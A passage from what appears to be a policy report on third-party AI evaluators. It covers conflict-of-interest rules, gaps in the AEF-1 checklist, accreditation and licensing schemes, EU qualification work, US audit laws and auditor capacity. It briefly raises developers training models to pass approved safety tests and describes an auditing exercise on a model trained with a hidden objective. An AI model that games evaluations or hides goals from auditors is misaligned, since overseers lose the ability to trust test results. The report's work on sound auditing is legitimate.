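- It has no "other significant commercial business" with those companies.
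- It accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

The letter allows Anthropic to pay Faculty for an evaluation, and the payment meets the third condition if the amount is the same whatever Faculty finds. However, Accenture's wider business with Anthropic appears to breach the second condition. The letter does not define "significant", so Accenture could argue that sales linked to Claude are a small share of its total sales. Defining the term by the kind of service, as in accounting, would leave less room for argument than setting a percentage.

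The signatories also want evaluators to be confident that their funding will continue after they reach an unflattering conclusion. A levy or a long contract could provide that confidence, but a fee that the company renews each year could not. The signatories ask each developer to embed several organisations and let them tell the public where they disagree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has similarly cautioned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

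Some signatories work for evaluators that would compete with Accenture, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. They would benefit from a rule that excluded consultancies. But Congress put a similar limit on accounting firms after Enron, so the argument does not depend on the signatories' motives.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The letter cites AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, as one example of how to write such conditions down. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. The standard bars the developer from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist turns these rules into questions that the evaluator answers in its report.

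*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) tests the checklist against an invented case. An evaluator used to work for the company he is evaluating and gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a much better-paid job. Bak-Coleman concludes that no question on the checklist would specifically catch any of this.

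The clearest gap is in the employment question, which covers only jobs that staff hold at the developer or a direct competitor while they work on the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks contributors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

The gap has mattered in practice. METR answered no to the question for its study of how fast Anthropic was speeding up AI research, even though one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the study. Bak-Coleman's evidence is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR evidently did tell readers about the talks. He found no such disclosure on the checklist for METR's Frontier Risk Report, although a contributor had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies the report covered.

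AEF-1 is also weak on competitors. It requires an evaluator to disclose a stake held by a rival of the company being evaluated, but doesn't expressly forbid the rival from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations those ties affect.

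Adding disclosure questions about the past four years, current job talks, close relatives and donors' investments would easily close most of these gaps. Bans are harder, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. If half of all qualified evaluators had worked for a frontier developer in the past four years, a four-year ban on all evaluation work would halve the supply. A better rule for now would bar people from evaluating their own former employer for a year or two but let them evaluate its competitors with full disclosure.

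AEF-1 is a checklist, so it cannot stop evaluators from wanting to be invited back. Bak-Coleman counts this among its failings, but only a contract, a levy or a law could fix the problem.

### What accreditation would certify

Accreditation is formal recognition by a public or professional body that an evaluator is competent and independent. A scheme could accredit the people, the organisation or the method they use. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that an evaluator qualified in biology could not present itself as an expert on hacking.

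The paper also proposes that governments create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. This nonprofit would write standards for the government to approve and could take away an auditor's accreditation. A nonprofit could probably revise its standards faster than a government department.

Fathom's 2025 proposal gives the government a more direct role: licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs) to test whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence helps only if the regulator is willing to withdraw it. US regulators had formally recognised the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to many of the mortgage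 investments that failed in 2007 and 2008. The banks selling those investments chose and paid the agencies, and could switch to others. IVOs that compete for developers' business would face the same temptation to be lenient.

Accrediting methods too early is also dangerous, because researchers have no settled tests for some risks, including loss of control. If an official body approved today's tests, evaluators might keep using them after they had stopped working, because new methods would need approval. Developers could also train their models to pass the approved tests. Buyers and politicians might then trust a certificate that is weak evidence of safety.

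A scheme could start with what people already know how to check. Even without agreement on the best test for deception, an inspector can confirm that an evaluator discloses its funding, protects confidential data, isolates its test environments and keeps full records.

Competence is harder to judge, but a practical examination could measure some of it. Suppose an accrediting body prepares ten models, each with a hidden fault, and passes any evaluator that finds at least eight of the faults. An evaluator that finds each fault with probability 0.5 would pass only about 5% of the time, and one that finds each with probability 0.9 would pass about 93% of the time. In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth had only black-box access, so an accrediting body would have to give every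 candidate the same access. The examination would also need new faults each time, and it could not cover faults that nobody has thought of planting.

### The EU's work on qualifications

The EU's code of practice describes a qualified evaluator in such general terms that developers could reject applicants and then claim the exemption for failed searches. In June 2026 the AI Office began seeking a more precise description. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announced an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have. The workshop is meant to gather opinions for future requirements, but the call gives no date for them and no commitment that they will be binding.

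The AI Office planned to choose participants for their experience in testing general-purpose models or their record in AI governance. These criteria are sensible, but they favour existing evaluators, who would benefit from rules that newcomers struggle to meet. For instance, requiring five years of work on frontier models would exclude nearly everyone outside a few companies and institutes. The Office could ask universities and testing laboratories from other industries which requirements would keep them out.

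### What the new laws require

California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The American measures so far do quite different things.

| Measure | Stage | What it means for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | A state framework for IVOs |
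| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | A state registry of AI auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Annual audits |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | A pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026; still a bill in October | Would bring IVOs into federal law |

A framework and a registry let developers and buyers see which auditors are officially recognised, and they give the state a way to discipline auditors. They do not by themselves create work for auditors, whereas the Illinois rule does by requiring an audit every year.

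Anthropic backed both California laws in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them. OpenAI would prefer a single federal requirement. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has also spoken in favour of the IVO provision in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that Fathom helped draft. Connecticut and Virginia have taken steps towards their own IVOs, so a company could eventually face several state schemes with different standards for the same audit.

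The one-page White House accord leaves each company responsible for the safety of its own technology. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a company breaks no law if it hires no evaluator or tells its evaluator very little.

### Will the audits arrive before the auditors?

How to build the supply depends on how thorough the audits have to be. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years of work, and covers only part of what the company does. If ten developers each needed an assessment of that size every year for each of four kinds of risk, evaluators would have to supply 80 person-years of work a year. METR has fewer than 80 staff, including those who do no evaluations. An audit that only checked whether a company had followed its own published safety framework would take far fewer people, and large accounting firms could probably do much of it.

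If a law required thorough audits in 2028 and too few people were qualified to do them, the audits would probably be superficial. Developers would hire whoever was available, and large firms with little experience of frontier models would have an advantage over small specialist groups. Evaluators might also move their best staff from research on better tests to routine audits, because audits would bring in steady income.

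If every requirement is delayed until there are enough auditors, few organisations will train people for the work, because nobody will have to buy it. Evaluators can plan for 2028 now that Illinois has set a date. Governments can also create demand sooner as customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that they require audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strictest rules for areas such as defence and health.

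A phased start would let the supply of evaluators grow along with demand. On the same assumptions, auditing three developers in the first year would take 24 person-years, six in the second year would take 48, and all ten in the third would take 80. The developers with the most capable models should be audited first. Early audits could concentrate on records, security and the company's own promises, while researchers work on tests for risks that nobody can yet measure well. Each team could also take on trainees from a newer organisation, who could then help staff the second year's audits.

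A phased requirement can also turn into a permanent exemption. After the Enron scandal, the United States required outside auditors to check companies' internal financial controls. Large companies had to comply from late 2004, but regulators repeatedly postponed the rule for small ones, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. A phased AI law should therefore set the date of every stage at the start and require the regulator to publish its reasons for any delay. It should also choose which companies comply last by what their models can do, not by company size, because a small company can develop a dangerous model.
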